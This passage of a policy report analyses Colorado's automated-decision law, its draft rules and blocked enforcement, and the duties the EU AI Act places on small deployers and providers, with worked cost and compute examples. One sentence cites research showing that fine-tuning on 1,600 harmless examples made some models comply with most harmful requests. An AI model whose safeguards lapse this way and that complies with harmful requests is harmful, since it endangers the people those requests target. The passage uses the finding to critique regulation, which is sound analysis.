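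The case for exempting small firms is that some of the required work takes the same time at every firm. If an impact assessment takes 80 hours, it adds eight minutes per application for a lender with 600 applications a year, and about five seconds for one with 60,000. Letters and reviews take more time as a firm makes more decisions. If the smaller lender refuses 240 people, spends five extra minutes on each letter and conducts 24 one-hour reviews, it needs 44 hours a year. A lender 100 times as large would need about 100 times as long.

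These hours are only illustrative. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses.

Small firms have less need for an exemption when duties grow with the number of decisions, so Colorado had a reasonable case for dropping its exemption. But the repeal helped large deployers most. An online lender with 5,000 employees no longer needs the programme or the assessment, though it could easily have afforded them. The small lender with an unmodified tool was already exempt from both.

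A threshold based on the number of people affected would fit the risk better than one based on headcount. California's rules on automated decisions, which also apply from January 1, come closer to this. They exempt a business that has less than about $28 million in yearly revenue, handles the data of fewer than 100,000 people or households, and earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The Denver lender would probably be exempt there. Colorado could have kept a duty to test for any firm that makes many decisions or fine-tunes its tool, and relied on vendors to test the tools that other firms use.

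### The attorney general's draft rules

The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1 that explain the notices, corrections and reviews. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a first draft on August 11 and a public hearing on October 26. The office issued a revised draft on October 6. The August draft already created more work than the statutes suggested, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026).

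The October draft presumes that a score materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and the outcome was consistent with it. The lender could rebut this by showing, for example, that the officer had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion independently. That will sometimes happen, but without the presumption, a firm could avoid its duties by claiming that its officers ignored the score, and applicants could not disprove it. An officer who does review the file can write down the reasons at the time, which gives the lender evidence for a rebuttal.

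The Chamber's objection to the rule on data sources is stronger. The draft requires deployers to name these sources, which assumes they know where their vendors get information. A 30-person lender knows only what its vendor tells it, and the statute limits this duty to information the deployer receives from the developer.

The Chamber also wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Banking and technology groups also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy group, the Consumer Federation of America, and Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

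### A law the state cannot yet enforce

The April court order also covers the new law, because it applies to any replacement passed in the same legislative session. The attorney general cannot act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. If the lender sends no letters in January, the state may never be able to penalise it for that.

Lawyers disagree about when xAI has to make its request. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the new law's passage and got a deadline of June 11. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) counts from the end of the rulemaking. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) refers to "final adoption of rulemaking" implementing the Act or its replacement, which fits the later date better. If the attorney general adopted the rules on December 31, xAI would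 have until January 28, and the court would rule after that. xAI may also need new arguments, because the new law dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, which xAI and the Justice Department had attacked.

Enforcement will probably be light once it begins. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a firm gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. That grace period ends in 2030. For the budget year to June 2027, the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

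The order restrains only the attorney general. An applicant who believes the lender discriminated against her can still sue under existing anti-discrimination law. The lender's records of the score, the tool's version and the officer's reasons would then be important evidence.

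## The European Union's duties for deployers

Colorado repealed its broad AI law before it took effect. The European Union has kept its AI Act of 2024, but in July 2026 it postponed the heaviest duties to December 2027 or later. The Act does not exempt small deployers from those duties. If the 30-person lender were in Dublin instead of Denver, it would have to monitor its scoring tool, keep the tool's logs and assess how the tool might affect people's rights.

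### Providers and deployers

The Act calls a foundation model a general-purpose AI model. A company that develops one and puts it on the EU market, such as OpenAI or Mistral, is a model provider. A system provider develops a finished product, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. These definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law. Under them, the vendor of the council's chatbot is a provider and only the council is a deployer. All the duties below use "deployer" in this narrower sense.

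Model providers must give system providers documentation of the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, and the type and origin of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They don't have to give deployers anything similar, so a council using the system learns only what its vendor passes on. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from this documentation requirement unless the model is among the most capable.

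An organisation can be both provider and deployer. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds an internal tool on Meta's Llama and offers it to staff under the company's name. The company is then a provider, but this makes little difference for an ordinary office tool, because most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential services, along with safety components of products such as medical devices. A tool that assesses whether a resident qualifies for help with local tax is probably high-risk, while a chatbot that explains the rules is probably not.

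### A recruiter who builds a ranking agent

CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) shows how a user can become a provider without noticing. Suppose a 12-person recruitment agency uses Microsoft's Copilot to translate CVs and tidy their wording, and its recruiters judge every candidate themselves. Microsoft is the provider, the agency is a deployer, and the use is not high-risk.

The agency then uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. By giving a general-purpose product a high-risk purpose, the agency may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment that the agent meets the Act's requirements. Microsoft promoted the guide and has an interest in telling customers that these duties are theirs, but the guide's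 interpretation fits the text of the Act.

An agency's duties under the EU's AI Act can depend on a system's purpose, so the agency might take on new duties without building anything. A recruiter who regularly pastes 40 CVs into Copilot and asks for the best five has arguably changed Copilot's purpose.

A deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. In each case, the original provider must normally help the new one by sharing documentation and known failures and giving it access for testing. But it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the agency with all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them. The Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its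 suppliers to agree in writing on the help the provider needs, but a 12-person agency will probably have to accept Microsoft's standard terms.

The agency has less burdensome options. It could buy a ranking tool from a vendor that has already done the provider's work, and remain a deployer. It could also limit its agent to sorting CVs into a searchable database, which the Commission's draft guidelines treat as a narrow task that can be exempt from the high-risk rules. As the agent's provider, it would still have to document why the exemption applies and register the agent in an EU database.

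### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

A firm that fine-tunes a foundation model can become a model provider as well. In its guidelines, the Commission presumes this only when the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original model. Computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission (2025) describes ways to estimate the total from the hardware or from the model's architecture. A common formula based on architecture is 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens (pieces of words).

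Suppose the council's vendor downloads a model with 8 billion weights, which the supplier trained on 15 trillion tokens. The vendor fine-tunes it with three passes over 10,000 sample replies of 500 tokens each.

| | Tokens | Computing (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold, one third of that | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The vendor's fine-tuning | 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |

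The vendor would have to use more than 330,000 times as much training compute to cross the threshold. If it neither knew nor could estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold would be one third of 10²³ FLOP, or one third of 10²⁵ for the most capable models, according to Freshfields. Even the lower of these thresholds is about 46,000 times what the vendor used. The Commission's guidelines say it expects few current modifications to qualify, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

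A firm that did cross the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports BMW's concern that only the original model's builder can meet some duties, such as a copyright policy or disclosures about cybersecurity. The limit on documentation partly addresses that concern, but the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

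The threshold sensibly exempts small firms from rules written for large developers such as OpenAI, but it is based on how much effort goes into modifying a model, not on how dangerous the modified model is. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning on 1,600 harmless examples made some models comply with most harmful requests.

The rules on high-risk systems deal with this better. If the Dublin lender fine-tunes its scoring tool in a way the vendor did not plan for in its original assessment, and the change affects the tool's compliance, the lender becomes the system's provider no matter how little computing power it used. A vendor can prevent this by deciding in advance what customers may fine-tune and including those changes in the assessment.

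### What a deployer has to do

Suppose the council buys a high-risk tool that reads applications for help with local tax and scores how likely each applicant is to qualify. Most of the council's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 27 adds the rights assessment. Article 4 covers staff training and Article 50 covers transparency, and both also apply to systems that are not high-risk.

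| Duty | What the council would do | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Turn them into a short procedure for benefits staff | Instructions that state the tool's purpose and limits |
| Human oversight | Give a trained officer the time and authority to overrule a score | A way to see which evidence led to the score |
| Input data | Check that scanned forms are complete and legible | A description of the data the tool expects |
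| Monitoring | Check a sample of scores against the full files | The expected error rate, and notice of changes |
| Risks and serious incidents | Stop using the tool if it presents a risk, and alert the provider and the authority | A contact who replies quickly |
| Logs | Keep them for at least six months | Copies, if the vendor hosts the tool |
| Registration | Check that the tool is in the EU database, then register its own use | A completed registration |
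| Telling people | Inform applicants, and inform staff before using a high-risk system on them | A plain description of what the tool does |
| Rights assessment | Assess who could suffer harm and plan a response | Known risks, and any assessment the provider has made |
| Staff literacy | Train staff for the tools they use | Examples of typical mistakes |
| Transparency | Label deepfakes, and AI-written public information that nobody has reviewed | A notice in chatbots, and machine-readable marks in generated content |

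The instructions matter most because the duties on oversight and monitoring refer to them. They are hard to write for a product with many uses. Jungheinrich, a German maker of forklift trucks, told Hacker and colleagues that a provider cannot give a deployer all the information because it does not know what the deployer will use the system for. The council should therefore describe its intended use to the vendor in writing before buying, and ask whether the instructions cover it.

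Monitoring is manageable for a small council, but slow. Suppose the instructions give an error rate of 5% and an officer rechecks 25 cases a month. Two errors in the first month would be little evidence that the true rate was higher. After a year, 24 errors in 300 cases would be a rate of 8%. If the true rate were 5%, a rate at least that high would occur less than 2% of the time. The council would then have good reason to contact the vendor, and to suspend the tool if the errors were denying people money.

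Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as death or serious harm to health. If the tool consistently gave disabled applicants lower scores because their forms had extra pages, the council might have to report it immediately, first to the provider and then to the market surveillance authority.

The duty to keep logs covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a council whose vendor hosts the tool needs a contract that gives it copies. The six-month minimum is also short for a benefits dispute. The council could lawfully delete the record of a resident's score before she appeals in the eighth month, unless another law required it to keep the record longer.

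Only some deployers have to write a rights assessment: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The council and the Dublin lender must each write one before first using the tool, but the recruitment agency does not have to. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could affect, the likely harms, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the authority. In similar cases, deployers can rely on the provider's assessment, so one provider's careful assessment could save 50 councils much of the work.

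The staff literacy duty is already in force. When a caseworker uses ChatGPT to draft a letter, the council must have taken some steps to help her understand its risks. Most of the transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The provider must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. CMS points out that a firm that builds a product on a supplier's model and offers that product under the firm's own name must meet the marking duty itself. The marking duty applies to a translation but not to a spelling check.

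### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The regulation explains that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
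|---|---|---|
| Staff literacy | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, but the duty is softer |
| Duties of model providers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, labelling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking generated content, for products already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
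| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any individual's level. A council that runs a relevant training session and offers help afterwards can reasonably argue that it complies, even if some staff remember little.

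High-risk systems already on the market by the new date are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells a single copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool without meeting those duties. CMS calls this a "strategically valuable opportunity". For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

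A product built on a foundation model may not keep the exemption for long, because its vendor has to switch models when the supplier retires the one it uses. The regulation's explanatory text does not settle whether switching models is a significant change to the design. If it is, many of these products will lose the exemption at their next upgrade, and vendors will have a reason to delay upgrades, including ones that make the product safer.

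### Who gets the relief

The amendment extends several concessions for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps". These have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Most of the size-based concessions help providers.

| Change or concession | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of any size |
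| Softer literacy duty | Providers and deployers of any size |
| Permission to use sensitive data to look for bias | Providers and deployers of any size |
| Rights assessment can reuse parts of a data protection assessment | Deployers that have to write one |
| Shorter technical documentation | Small, medium-sized and small mid-cap providers |
| Quality management scaled to the firm's size | Small, medium-sized and small mid-cap providers |
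| Priority access to supervised test programmes | Mainly small, medium-sized and small mid-cap providers |
| Lower maximum fines | Providers and deployers up to small mid-cap size, except that small mid-caps get no reduction for banned uses |

Deployers have more time to comply, but the duties in Article 26 did not change. A 12-person recruitment agency that buys a ranking tool will have the same duties as a company with 12,000 employees. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to banks, which gives it an advantage over the agency. The council gets none of the size-based relief because it is not a business.

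The cap on fines helps small firms. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small firms. A small firm with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

The permission to use sensitive data is of limited use to a small deployer. It lets the council use data on ethnicity or health to check a tool for bias, if no other data would work and the council follows strict safeguards, including one that bars any other party from receiving or accessing the data. But a small council, like the Denver lender, would need its vendor to pool results from many customers. The safeguard seems to rule out sharing the records the vendor would need, though councils might still be able to share anonymous totals.

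### How ready small firms are

Hacker and colleagues held 15 interviews with representatives of companies, business associations and civil society groups in September and October 2025, and a workshop with 15 participants. Most of the companies supported the Act's aims but could not tell what it required of them. One small legal technology firm thought that smaller organisations find compliance harder and that some would avoid AI altogether. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers, so companies with complaints may have been more likely to take part.

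Buyers unsure of the legal requirements were already asking vendors to guarantee compliance. Tiplu, a German health software company, described tenders requiring a product that "currently and in the future meets all legal requirements that may apply". No vendor can know whether its product will meet future requirements, so a buyer would learn more by asking whether the product is high-risk and who its provider is.

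Other evidence is more limited. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners, seven of whom (47%) spent less than ten hours a month checking legal requirements such as the Act's. The work may be light, or they may have barely begun. An adviser who assessed about a dozen deployers writes in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams spend weeks debating whether they are providers or deployers, then stop. Tech Monitor reported an earlier survey of 500 German managers in which 35.7% felt well prepared but only 26.2% of companies had begun preparing, so some of the managers who felt prepared must have worked at companies that had not started.

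Small firms often rely on free advice instead of a lawyer. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes the online tools that have appeared to meet this demand. Law firms also publish summaries, but these can contain mistakes. A table in DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the deadline for marking content from existing products as December 2027. The correct deadline, given in the text, was this week, in December 2026, so a vendor that read only the table would have missed it.

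The best-known cost estimates are for providers. dotmagazine (2025) reports that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A small vendor of a high-risk product may have to spend about this much, although the amendment lets it use a simpler system. Deployers do not need a quality management system, so these figures overstate the cost of using AI.

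Estimates for deployers are harder to find. The council might spend 40 hours on the rights assessment, 25 on procedures and training, and two hours a week on monitoring. At €50 an hour, that would cost about €3,300 initially and €5,200 a year. These hours are only a guess, but the initial work would have to take more than 50 times as long to cost as much as the provider's.

### Whether small firms need more relief

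ACT, the trade group that also told GSA about the burden on small businesses, welcomed the delay but argued that a later deadline doesn't make compliance cheaper. It cited Commission estimates that compliance costs hundreds of thousands of euros for each high-risk product. It also wanted more templates and practical tools, relief for firms that build on foundation models, and a clearer account of how the Act fits with data protection law.

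Toffaletti heads the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, and he supports the Act's goals. Before the amendment, he objected in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that the EU had promised standards, guidance and supervised test programmes, then prepared to enforce the rules without them. Large companies can pay lawyers to fill such gaps. Empion, a German recruitment technology company, told Hacker and colleagues that firms that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage because others ignored it while nobody was enforcing it.

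ACT also warns that too few bodies are approved to assess high-risk products. The shortage could delay a medical device, but it should matter less to a recruiter or a council, because among the listed high-risk uses only biometric systems currently need assessment by such a body.

Civil society groups think the EU has already conceded too much. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that many of the delays were closely linked to economic interests. He found it hypocritical to cause delays and then use them as a reason to reopen the debate. Other groups feared that vague boundaries would let companies avoid the high-risk rules by classifying their own systems as not high-risk.

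The amendment gives them some grounds for this fear. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) reports that legislators rejected the Commission's proposal to stop requiring providers to register systems they had judged exempt. But providers no longer have to publish their reasons for claiming the exemption. A job applicant or a journalist can see that a provider has claimed an exemption for a recruitment tool, and on which ground, but must rely on the authorities to ask why.

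The delay also leaves people outside the industry with less protection. Until December 2027, the Act will not require a recruiter who uses a high-risk tool to have a trained person oversee it, or to tell a candidate that it helped to reject her. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but she may not know that she has anything to complain about.

The case for exempting small businesses is strongest for vendors, which face the large fixed costs. It is weaker for deployers, because a small agency can reasonably tell candidates about its tool, read the instructions and check some of the results. Exempting the agency would remove these protections and save it fairly little. A ready-made monitoring plan for a common recruitment tool, including the sample size and a letter to candidates, would help it more.
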